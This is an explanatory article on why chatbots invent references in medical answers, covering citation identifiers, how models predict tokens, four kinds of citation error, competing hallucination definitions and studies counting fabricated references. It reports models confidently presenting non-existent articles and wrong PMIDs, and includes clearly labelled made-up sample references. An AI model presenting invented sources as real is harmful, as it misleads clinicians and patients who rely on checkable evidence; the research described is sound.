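# Why language models invent references in medical answers

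## What a medical reference contains and how a chatbot writes one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. Patients, students and doctors put medical questions to them, and many ask for the evidence too, in which case the answer usually comes with references to journal articles. Some of those references are wrong. The article may not exist, or the number beside it may open a paper about a different disease. Such errors are a form of hallucination, the usual word for model output that reads as plausible but is false, or lacks the backing of the source it should rest on. (Researchers call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts material in the model's input, and extrinsic if that material neither supports nor contradicts it.)

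In medicine, a reference lets a clinician check a claim before acting on it. Suppose a chatbot recommends daily low-dose aspirin to a healthy 75-year-old to prevent a heart attack. In *Effect of Aspirin on Cardiovascular Events and Bleeding in the Healthy Elderly*, McNeil, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) compared this treatment with a placebo over a median of 4.7 years. Cardiovascular disease was about as common with aspirin as without it (10.7 against 11.3 events per 1,000 person-years, a difference that chance could explain), but major bleeding was more common with aspirin (8.6 events against 6.2). A doctor who reads that paper will reconsider the prescription, but if the chatbot's reference doesn't lead to a real paper, the doctor has only the chatbot's claim to go on.

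*Is it worth publishing Open Access?*, a 2026 study of medical education journals, cites a systematic review which found that doctors have up to 1.5 questions per patient in practice and leave as many as 77% of them unanswered because they lack time and access. The same shortage makes a ready-made answer attractive and makes it easy to skip checking its references.

### The parts of a reference

The aspirin trial, known as ASPREE, led to three separate papers, as NEJM Journal Watch notes. The main one asked whether aspirin helps older people stay alive and free of dementia and lasting physical disability. Its publication details, which JournalFeed (2025), a digest for clinicians, lists under its summary of the trial, are these:

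| Part | In this reference |
|---|---|
| Authors | McNeil JJ, Woods RL, Nelson MR and others |
| Title | Effect of Aspirin on Disability-free Survival in the Healthy Elderly |
| Journal | New England Journal of Medicine |
| Date | 18 October 2018 |
| Volume and issue | 379, issue 16 |
| Pages | 1499–1508 |
| DOI | 10.1056/NEJMoa1800722 |
| PMID | 30221596 |

Anyone who knows the field could guess some of the authors, title, journal and date from the subject alone, since large drug trials often appear in this journal and McNeil's name is on all three ASPREE papers. The volume follows from the date because the journal publishes two volumes a year. Late 2018 is volume 379, and February 2021, when Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) published their trial of dexamethasone for Covid-19, is volume 384. Page numbers are harder to guess. The number 1499 can't be worked out from the paper's subject, aspirin,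 because it depends on what else the editors put in the issue.

The last two rows are identifiers. A DOI is a permanent identifier that a publisher registers for a publication. Its prefix (10.1056 in this case) belongs to the registrant, who makes up the suffix after the slash. The DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, part of its handbook, treats the whole DOI as an opaque string from which nobody can infer anything definite. Crossref, the agency where many scholarly publishers register their DOIs, advises its members to pick suffixes at random and leave out dates and journal initials, partly because people and software otherwise try to predict DOIs that nobody has registered.

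The New England Journal's suffixes do not follow that advice. They begin with the journal's initials, and the next two digits appear to match the year: 18 for the aspirin papers and 20 for the dexamethasone trial, which was first published online in 2020. The remaining five digits have no visible pattern, so someone who has worked out the rest still has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the right article.

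A PMID is the number that PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, gives each record. PubMed assigns these numbers in sequence as new records come in, according to the University of Zurich's library help page *PMID (PubMed Identifier)*. A PMID therefore gives at most a rough idea of when a record arrived, and doesn't depend on the record's title, subject or authors.

### PubMed, PubMed Central and Crossref

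PubMed belongs to the US National Library of Medicine. It has more than 40 million citations and abstracts, according to *Standalone Intra-Articular Injections for Temporomandibular Joint Disorders*, a 2026 review that used it as a source. The library says PubMed does not include full articles but often links to them. The largest part of PubMed is MEDLINE, which covered more than 5,200 journals at the end of 2023. A committee advises the library on which journals to admit to MEDLINE, and the library indexes each article under a fixed vocabulary of medical subject terms.

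PubMed Central, easily confused with PubMed, is an archive of full-text articles that anyone can read for free. *The word and the way*, a 2026 paper on training language models for German medical text, reports that the archive holds over 10 million articles. Many of them are still under copyright, so software isn't always allowed to reuse them. The main ASPREE paper is in the archive under a third identifier, PMC6426126.

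Crossref covers every field of scholarship. It counted 180,034,490 records in its database on 14 March 2026, 67% of them for journal articles. Publishers and other members supply the records and are responsible for correcting them, and anyone can search them for free. An article missing from PubMed may still exist in a journal outside PubMed's scope, so Crossref is a sensible second place to look. Crossref is also incomplete, because it is one of nine agencies that register DOIs.

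Looking up a PMID takes a few seconds. The National Library of Medicine's *PubMed User Guide* (2021) tells readers to type the number into the search box, and PubMed then shows the matching record. PMIDs never change and the library never reuses them, so 30221596 should always open the main aspirin paper. The reader can then compare the title and authors on the screen with those in the reference. A reader who has no PMID can paste in the title instead. PubMed uses fuzzy matching for such searches and returns the best match even when one of the terms is wrong. This helps with a misremembered title, but a search for an article that does not exist may bring up a real one with a similar name, and the reader can tell the two cases apart only by comparing the references word by word.

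### How a language model writes

A language model contains none of these databases. It is the result of training on a very large body of text, which Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, put at trillions of words.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. During training, tokens that often occur together get vectors close to each other. In Resnik and Hosseini's example, "dog" ends up near "puppy" and far from "dinosaur". Software usually splits a long number into several tokens, so a model might handle the PMID of the aspirin paper as 302, 215 and 96.

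Training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If that token was "379" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5. With a probability of 0.01, it would be about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time.

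To write an answer, the model runs the same calculation on the user's question. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and the model calculates again with the longer text as its input. For a reference made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability that the model writes exactly that reference is a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and all the tokens before it. The formula is the same for every part of the reference, but some parts are much harder to predict than others. After a question about aspirin in old age, "McNeil" is a reasonable continuation, and after "New England Journal of Medicine 2018" so is "379". After "PMID:", the pattern of millions of other references makes it nearly certain that digits follow, and shows roughly how many. But unless training on this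 particular reference has left a strong trace in the weights, many sequences of digits are about equally likely, and the software picks one anyway. The output looks just as tidy whether or not there is such a trace, and Resnik and Hosseini point out that current tools attach no estimate of certainty to their answers.

In the process described so far, the model answers from memory, producing a reference from its trained weights alone. Fiorillo (2026), in *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, contrasts this with a search engine, which finds documents that already exist. Many chatbots can now also use retrieval, in which software searches a source such as PubMed and places the records it finds in the model's input before the model answers. The model still writes one token at a time, but the right PMID is now in its input, and copying eight digits from there is far easier than reconstructing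 them from the weights. Retrieval does much less to ensure that the article supports the sentence that cites it.

### Four ways for the same reference to go wrong

A *fabricated reference* is a reference to a work that does not exist. This one is made up for illustration:

> McNeil JJ, Woods RL and others. Effect of Aspirin on Sleep Quality in the Healthy Elderly. New England Journal of Medicine 2019;380:812–821.

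This article does not exist, although its authors and journal are real, its volume fits the year, and its title follows the wording of the real ASPREE papers. Fiorillo describes the same mixture in references from ChatGPT's answers to medical questions. They named researchers who do work in the field and a reputable journal, but the combination was not in any database.

A *corrupted reference* points to a real work but gets one or more details wrong. Again made up for illustration:

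> McNeil JJ, Woods RL and others. Effect of Aspirin on Disability-free Survival in the Healthy Elderly. New England Journal of Medicine 2019;379:1519–1528.

The year is off by one, and the page numbers come from a sister paper, *Effect of Aspirin on All-Cause Mortality in the Healthy Elderly* (2018). A reader who searches for the title will still find the right article, so the harm is mostly lost time. People also make this sort of mistake. JournalFeed had to correct the citation in its post on the trial in June 2025.

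With a *misattributed identifier*, the PMID or DOI is valid but leads to a different article from the one named. For example, if the DOI in the table's real reference were changed to 10.1056/NEJMoa1803955, the link would open the mortality paper. Similarly, if PMID 30221596 appeared beside the title of the cardiovascular paper, it would lead to the paper on disability. The wrong articles in these examples concern the same trial, but a PMID that a model has guessed could belong to any article in biomedicine. It will probably match some record, because PubMed numbers its records in sequence and has more than 40 million of them. Software that only tests whether an identifier exists would therefore pass most guessed PMIDs. A guessed DOI is more likely not to exist, since a journal uses only a small share of the suffixes that fit its pattern.

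The fourth error is the *unsupported citation*, which correctly identifies a real work that does not support the claim. For example, a correct reference to the ASPREE trial might follow the sentence "Daily low-dose aspirin helps healthy older people live longer without disability" (a claim made up for illustration). According to NEJM Journal Watch, about 10% of participants in each group died or developed dementia or persistent disability. A database lookup won't reveal the mismatch, so someone has to read at least the abstract.

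A reference can also support only part of a claim, which is harder to spot. Horby and colleagues found that dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days among patients in hospital with Covid-19, from 25.7% to 22.9%. Among those who needed no oxygen or ventilator, 17.8% died with the drug and 14.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance but shows no sign of benefit. If a chatbot recommends dexamethasone for everyone in hospital with Covid-19 and cites this trial correctly, the trial still doesn't support the recommendation for patients who need no oxygen or ventilator, who were about a quarter of those studied.

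### Why the four need separate counts

Studies that pool these errors can report very different rates for similar behaviour. Fiorillo describes a test in which Bhattacharyya and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write short medical papers with 115 references in total. Of these, 47% were fabricated and another 46% were real articles with wrong details, so the error rate is 47% if only invented articles count and 93% if every flaw counts. One reference can also have several faults, such as a wrong year and another article's PMID, so the shares for each type of fault need not add up to the total.

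Authors also classify faulty references differently. Fiorillo lists three types: fully fabricated references, authentic ones with corrupted details, and "chimeric or misattributed" ones that combine elements of different real records. These types don't cover whether the article supports the claim. Resnik and Hosseini include that problem as contextually inaccurate citations, alongside nonexistent and bibliometrically incorrect ones. A reference with real authors and a title that none of them ever wrote is chimeric in Fiorillo's scheme, but it would count as fabricated in *The Lancet*'s 2026 audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. As Currier quotes it in *Fabricated citations* (2026), the audit's test is whether the claimed title matches any existing publication.

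The four also differ in how new they are. Unsupported citations were common long before chatbots. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis in which almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate, with major errors in about half of those. They suspect, however, that human researchers rarely invent articles, and they know of no reported case. The Lancet audit lists paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts, and deliberate misconduct among the possible origins, so a fabricated reference in a published paper strongly suggests that a language model wrote it but does not prove it.

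## Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, and where an invented reference belongs

The four reference errors are named for what is wrong with the reference, whereas "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe how a model's output relates to the text in its input. These two terms come from research on automatic summarisation, where the input always includes a text to summarise. They are harder to apply when a chatbot's only input is a medical question.

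### Origins in summarisation

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They called an error intrinsic if the program misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One summary called Khan a former mayor, which was an intrinsic error because both Khan and the office appear in the article. Another called Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic error because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

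Four programs and the BBC's own journalists summarized 500 articles, and three annotators marked the hallucinations in the summaries. Depending on the program, 17% to 20% of its summaries had an intrinsic hallucination and 63% to 72% had an extrinsic one. Only 7% of the journalists' summaries had an intrinsic hallucination, but 73% brought in outside material, slightly more than for any of the programs. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true, whereas more than 90% of the programs' extrinsic additions were wrong.

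An extrinsic statement can therefore be true. One program wrote that the mayoral election was in 2016, which was correct, although the article doesn't give the year.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, gave the definitions that later became standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. Some errors change category under these definitions. For example, the error about Khan would now be extrinsic, because the article on Goldsmith doesn't rule out that Khan was once mayor.

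If a patient's notes record a severe reaction to penicillin but the discharge summary reads "no known drug allergies", the hallucination is intrinsic, and anyone with the notes can catch it. If the summary lists type 2 diabetes and the notes never mention it, the hallucination is extrinsic. The patient may well have diabetes, but only something outside the notes, such as a blood test, can show whether that is true. A reference that a model has invented from memory resembles the diabetes case, except that the place to check is PubMed or Crossref.

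Whether a hallucination is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what counts as the source. Ji and colleagues noted that question-answering researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, and so spoke of intrinsic hallucination. By that usage, an invented article would be intrinsic because it conflicts with the published record.

### Rival definitions

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, adapts the two terms to chatbots. It calls a hallucination extrinsic if the output is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic if the output is inconsistent with the input. It treats factuality, meaning correctness about the world, separately. If a published paper containing a fabricated reference becomes training data, a model that reproduces the reference exactly makes a factual error, but by these definitions it does not hallucinate.

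The drawback is that outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues worked around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assumed most advanced models had trained on, and by asking about things that do not exist, such as made-up product brands. The 13 models they tested answered as if these things existed in 7% to 86% of cases. The second method suits fabricated references, since an article that nobody wrote is unlikely to be in the training data. It doesn't help with corrupted references, because when a model gives the wrong year for a real paper, an outsider can't tell whether the model garbled a correct record or copied a faulty one.

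The HalluLens definitions also overlap. Intrinsic hallucination includes statements that the input doesn't support, while the description of extrinsic hallucination mentions statements that the input can neither support nor refute. The added diabetes diagnosis fits both. Bang and colleagues' comments on summarisation would make it intrinsic, whereas Ji's definition makes it extrinsic.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced the pair altogether, arguing that chatbots take open-ended requests and mostly go wrong on facts. Their scheme has two main classes:

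- *Factuality hallucinations* conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified against them. A fabricated reference belongs here, in a subclass called factual fabrication. (Their example is an answer which claims that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence.) A wrong year in a real reference is a factual contradiction.
- *Faithfulness hallucinations* depart from the user's instruction, from the supplied context or from the answer's own logic. If a user asks for trials from the past five years and gets a genuine paper from 1998, the reference is real but the answer is unfaithful.

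Bang and colleagues object that this scheme mixes up hallucination with factuality and leaves no place for consistency with the training data. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that all these definitions share one structure. Each assumes a reference world W, which fixes what is true, and a conflict policy P, which settles which source wins when two disagree. Each claim c in an output y, written in response to an input x, is then true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

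y hallucinates with respect to (W, P) ⇔ there is a claim c in y with T(x, c) = false

The function T assigns the three values. For a medical reference, the obvious reference world is the published literature. The claim that a fabricated article exists is then false, whatever was in the model's input. The definition is narrower than Ji's in one respect, because a claim that the reference world leaves open is "unknown" and so isn't a hallucination.

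These differences affect published results. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that comparing performance across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing how they define hallucination.

These labels also lead to mistakes. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), an audit of references from ten models, takes its labels from HalluLens but reverses their definitions. It uses "intrinsic" for inconsistency with training data and "extrinsic" for deviation from the input context. The HalluLens paper states, "Extrinsic hallucination is where a generation is not consistent with the training data."

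Naser classifies fabricated references as extrinsic when there is no retrieval, because they aren't based on any source material given to the model. That label is correct by Ji's definition and generally by the actual HalluLens definition, but it doesn't follow from the definitions as Naser states them. When the input contains no source, an invented article can only be inconsistent with the training data, which is intrinsic by Naser's definitions. The slip doesn't affect the audit's counts, which depend on whether each reference matches a database record.

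Naser also uses "intrinsic" in a third sense, to mean a tendency built into the model, when concluding that requests for references trigger the fabrication. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) also mixes up the terms, tying intrinsic errors to a mismatch between facts and what the model has learned, and extrinsic ones to a lack of outside sources. Anyone comparing papers on the subject has to check each one's definitions first.

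### What happens when the source is in the input

Hallucination is easier to measure when evaluators can compare the output with its source sentence by sentence. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, made this comparison for clinical notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of consultations, mostly mock GP appointments. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, changing the prompt or the sequence of steps, which produced 450 notes.

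Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. A sentence in the note without evidence in the transcript counted as a hallucination, and a clinically relevant sentence missing from the note counted as an omission. Either error was classed as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

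| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but hallucinations were more likely to be major. Major hallucinations occurred most often in the plan section of the notes, which lists the next steps for colleagues and patients.

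Asgari and colleagues found the general schemes too coarse for clinical work and made their own categories. Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, meaning information in the note that was not in the transcript. Another 56 were negations, in which the note negated a clinically relevant fact, as with the reversed allergy. The remaining 53 mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. In Ji's terms, the fabrications are extrinsic and the negations intrinsic. Even though GPT-4 had the whole conversation in its input, the most common type of hallucination was information from outside it.

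The 1.47% is an average over very different set-ups. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the study's total. The two best prompts produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes and made slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions. The study tested only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken. All its authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts.

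The rate can't be compared with the 47% of references that ChatGPT-3.5 fabricated in the test by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. The models differ, and this rate counts sentences in clinical notes rather than references. Most of those sentences restate something from the transcript, while a model writing a reference from memory has no text to restate.

### How Kim and colleagues class medical errors

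*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by content and cause into twelve types, grouped in five clusters. One cluster covers fabricated sources or guidelines. The other four cover factual errors, outdated references, unfounded conclusions from merged or misread data, and faulty or incomplete reasoning.

One of their examples is a model that prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. They call this an input-conflicting hallucination and group it with the factual errors. It corresponds to an intrinsic hallucination. An answer that cites a non-existent phase III trial as proof that a cancer drug works is a research hallucination, which belongs to the cluster of fabricated sources. This type is the closest to a fabricated reference.

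The clusters overlap. An answer that quotes a non-existent guideline on high blood pressure can fall under outdated references, although the guideline is as much an invention as the trial. No type covers a real article with the wrong PMID.

Kim and colleagues first defined medical hallucination as any misleading medical content from a model. The abstract of a revised version, *Medical Hallucinations In Foundation Models And Their Impact On Healthcare*, limits it to errors that could alter clinical decisions. A wrong page number probably wouldn't qualify under the newer definition, but an invented trial could.

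### Where the four reference errors fall

The table applies Ji's definitions to the four errors and takes the model's input as the source.

| Error | Only the question in the input | Retrieved papers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Extrinsic | Extrinsic if the answer simply adds it; intrinsic if the answer presents it as one of the retrieved papers |
| Corrupted reference | Extrinsic | Intrinsic if the input has the correct detail; otherwise extrinsic |
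| Misattributed identifier | Extrinsic | Intrinsic if the input has the correct identifier; otherwise extrinsic |
| Unsupported citation | Extrinsic | Intrinsic if the claim contradicts the retrieved text; extrinsic if the text doesn't address it |

Every entry in the middle column is the same because a bare question contains nothing that a reference could contradict. For answers from memory, "extrinsic" therefore covers both an invented article and a wrong page number, and means only that the reference has to be checked outside the conversation.

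The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic becomes informative when the model uses retrieval. For example, a search might put the abstract of the main paper from ASPREE, a trial of aspirin in healthy older people, into the input. If the answer cites the paper for the claim that aspirin prolongs life without disability, it misreports the paper. This error is intrinsic, and a reader can see it by comparing the answer with the abstract. If the answer instead cites the paper for a claim about people with kidney disease, and the abstract doesn't mention them, the error is extrinsic, though the full article might show whether the paper supports the claim.

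A real title with another paper's PMID can be an intrinsic or an extrinsic error. The ASPREE paper on cardiovascular events, cited with the PMID of the paper on disability, is again an example. If the model wrote the reference from memory, the error is extrinsic. If the search returned both records and the model swapped their numbers, it is intrinsic. If the search returned the title and abstract without a PMID and the model filled one in, the error is extrinsic, even though the paper itself was in the input. This false pairing fits what Huang and colleagues call a relation error, which links real things in the wrong way. Some audits would miss it. Naser's matching score, for instance, counts title, authors and year but not the identifier.

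User mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose someone pastes in the main ASPREE reference with the year 2019 instead of 2018 and asks for a summary. Strictly applied, Ji's definition counts correcting the year as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the input, while copying the wrong year is faithful to the input. That classification is not very useful. Liu's conflict policy avoids the problem by letting the evaluator decide beforehand that the published record overrides what the user typed.

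Finally, a model instructed to cite only retrieved papers may add a correct reference from memory. By Ji's definition, the reference is still an extrinsic hallucination. A doctor might welcome the extra paper, but the developer would have reason to treat it as a fault, because the next reference from memory might be invented.

### The dispute over the word

Ji and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it described something useful, such as software that fills in missing detail to sharpen an image. Language researchers later used the term for errors. Ji and colleagues defend the comparison with psychological hallucinations, which feel real to the person who has them, because hallucinated text likewise appears to rest on something real and is hard to spot.

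Several doctors reject the comparison. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false details without recognising them as false and without meaning to deceive. They concede that fewer people understand the word.

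In letters to *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2023, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton called invented references an example of confabulation. He added that the word "hallucination" stigmatises people who really hallucinate. The internist Teva Brender agreed that the word should be replaced but had doubts about "confabulation". It means producing a false memory without intending to deceive, and describing software in terms of intentions makes it sound alive.

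Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo also find "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatising, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They would rather name each error after the fault in reasoning, for example "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization".

Emsley (2023), who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, asked ChatGPT for literature and could not trace several of the references it supplied. In the editorial *ChatGPT*, Emsley uses harsher terms for such output, "fabrications and falsifications", following the US Office of Research Integrity's definitions of research misconduct. These definitions concern people who make up or manipulate data and results, so they fit a program poorly. Emsley allows that "confabulation" would be the better word if there is no malicious intent.

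*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "hallucination" for the broad class of errors and "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may give the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. Likewise, a model that names a different non-existent article each time someone repeats a question is confabulating in this sense. If it gives the same wrong PMID every time, the cause is probably something else, such as an error in the training data.

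Researchers still disagreed about the term "hallucination" in 2026. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to *NEJM AI*, again argued for "confabulation" and proposed dividing it into ordinary and delusional kinds. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources and reported no global consensus on the term or on how to measure the errors it describes. That makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common the errors are.

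*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, uses "hallucination" for erroneous output in general and "fabrication" for the creation of sources, data or documents that do not exist. For references, the narrower term avoids most of the objections to "hallucination", because it describes the reference without implying that the model perceives or remembers anything. "Fabrication" can still suggest that the model means to deceive, so the review specifies that it implies no such intent.

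## Documented medical cases of invented titles, PMIDs and references

Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, described an early case. The two internists, who worked in Brooklyn, were answering a call from the journal *Cureus* for case reports written with ChatGPT, which had then been public for about three months. They asked it for a short paragraph on how homocysteine causes osteoporosis. (Homocysteine is an amino acid that builds up in people with an inherited disorder called homocystinuria and weakens their bones.)

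Two of the three mechanisms ChatGPT gave were correct and concerned the balance between the cells that build bone and the cells that break it down. The third, that homocysteine interferes with the way vitamin K activates the bone protein osteocalcin, was wrong. A lack of vitamin K does harm bone by reducing this activation, but homocysteine plays no part in it.

The doctors then asked for references to check the third mechanism. ChatGPT gave five, all dated to the early 2000s. None of the titles existed, and every PMID belonged to an unrelated paper. One reference was to "Homocysteine and bone metabolism" by M. Kallajoki and others, in *Osteoporosis International*, October 2002, with PMID 12352394. That PMID belongs to a urology paper about titanium staples in keyhole surgery, also from October 2002. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so the PMID fit the invented date, though one such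 match could be luck.

When Alkaissi and McFarlane asked for papers from the past ten years, ChatGPT returned the same list with later publication years, and the PMIDs again belonged to other papers.

Their other test was a short essay on the liver in late-onset Pompe disease, a rare metabolic disorder. The severe infantile form occasionally affects the liver, but the doctors knew of no published report of this in the late-onset form. ChatGPT still wrote a confident essay about it. The doctors had chosen the question because their own unpublished data hinted at such a link, so the claim may be true. The paper mentions no references for this essay, so this is a case of an unsupported claim rather than an invented reference.

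### Early counts, 2023 and 2024

Several teams soon measured how often chatbots invent references. In February 2023, three researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 twenty questions based on articles that four leading medical journals had published in late 2022. After each answer, they asked whether it had references. They had planned to have experts rate the cited papers' relevance, but they couldn't find the first six, so they counted how many references existed instead. Of the 59 references, 41 (69%) did not exist. The other 18 were 11 journal articles, five websites and two books. Eight of the journal article citations contained errors.

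For *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short papers for a general audience on 12 April 2023, one for each combination of ten specialties and three themes. The prompt required each paper to include at least three Medline references with PMIDs. Two researchers independently searched for all 115 references and found only eight without an error. Fiorillo's figures of 47% fabricated and 93% faulty come from this test.

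The PMID was wrong most often, in 93% of the 115 references, followed by the volume and page numbers (64% each) and the year (60%). Only eight PMIDs were right, and those must belong to the eight flawless references, so every real article with some other mistake also had the wrong PMID. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspected that the model handled numbers worse than words, and thought the references might have looked more accurate if they hadn't asked for PMIDs.

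Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, found far fewer invented references. They asked ChatGPT for 50 research topics suitable for medical undergraduates in India, then for a full protocol on each, with references and DOIs. Of the 178 references, 109 had a valid DOI. Another 41 were real but had a DOI that did not exist or belonged to a different article. The remaining 28 (16%) had no working DOI and did not turn up in a search.

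The rate is low partly because the rule was lenient. A reference passed if any part of an article, abstract or full text turned up online. Seven of the references were to the websites of bodies such as the World Health Organization, and three were to books. The topics were also broad, such as the effect of exercise on cognitive function, which leaves a model with many real papers to cite.

Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, tested whether chatbots could do the literature search for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the research on one question. They gave the July 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) the inclusion criteria from each of 11 published reviews of trials on the rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons around the shoulder joint. A reference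 counted as hallucinated if two of three details (title, first author and year) were wrong.

By this rule, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 55 of 139 references (39.6%), GPT-4 34 of 119 (28.6%) and Bard 95 of 104 (91.4%). Most of the real papers were not in the original human-written reviews, which included only 13 of GPT-3.5's references, 16 of GPT-4's and none of Bard's. When the two GPT models named a real paper, the title was almost always right (99%), but the DOI was right only 16% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 20% for GPT-4.

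Chelli and colleagues may have raised the rates by trying each prompt with and without a minimum number of papers and keeping whichever version produced the longer list. If a model runs out of papers it knows and invents the rest, longer lists will contain more invented ones.

### A score for faulty references

Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, proposed grading each reference instead of sorting it into real or fabricated. A reference gets two points each for errors in the title, journal, authors and DOI, and one point each for errors in the publication date, web link and relevance to the prompt. Scores range from 0 for a reference with no errors to 11 for one with every item wrong.

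Researchers gave six chatbots ten prompts, each asking for ten references. The median score was 11 for both ChatGPT-3.5 and Microsoft's Bing, 7 for Perplexity, and 1 for the academic tools Elicit and SciSpace. Bard produced no references and replied that it was unable to understand the request.

The score measures how much of a reference is wrong, not whether the article exists. A real article with a misspelt title, one missing co-author and no DOI gets six points. The relevance item is also strict, because the prompt's keywords must appear in the article's title, abstract or keyword list. References failed this item more often than any other (308 of 500), and even SciSpace failed it 60 times in 100, although none of its titles was wrong.

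### Counts from newer models

*Evaluating the reference accuracy of large language models in radiology* (2026) tested six models in December 2024. Each was told to "act as a radiology professor with 30 years of experience" and to answer 120 questions with four Medline references apiece, for a total of 480 references per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fabricated 3.1% of its references and Claude 3 Opus fabricated 18.3%. Three versions of ChatGPT fabricated between 27.7% and 52.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fabricated 60.6%.

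The gap was even wider for PMIDs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right number in 94.0% of its references, ChatGPT-4o in 23.1% and Gemini in 3.3%. The paper doesn't report whether any of the chatbots could search, so Claude may have looked the numbers up. If it was answering from memory, then not every language model guesses PMIDs badly.

Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, used a 331-question exam for dentists training as gum specialists. GPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 had to support each answer with a citation. A citation was "critically wrong" if it was fabricated, inaccessible or unrelated to the question. Claude's were critically wrong in 18 of 322 cases (5.6%). GPT-5.0 had 105 of 328 (32%) when the questions came one at a time, and 135 of 262 (52%) when they came all at once. (The paper's results section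 labels the 32% run GPT-4.0, but according to its methods section only GPT-5.0 and Claude had their citations checked.)

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) made the largest count for a single chatbot in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*. They turned 70 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into questions about hip fractures, rotator cuff injuries, hip dysplasia in children and cancer in the thigh bone. Five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 all 70 questions in February and March 2026. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references, of which 195 (7.1%) were fabricated. Fewer than half (1,350, or 49.3%) were correct in all seven parts that the students checked. Only 28 answers had a reference list with no mistakes.

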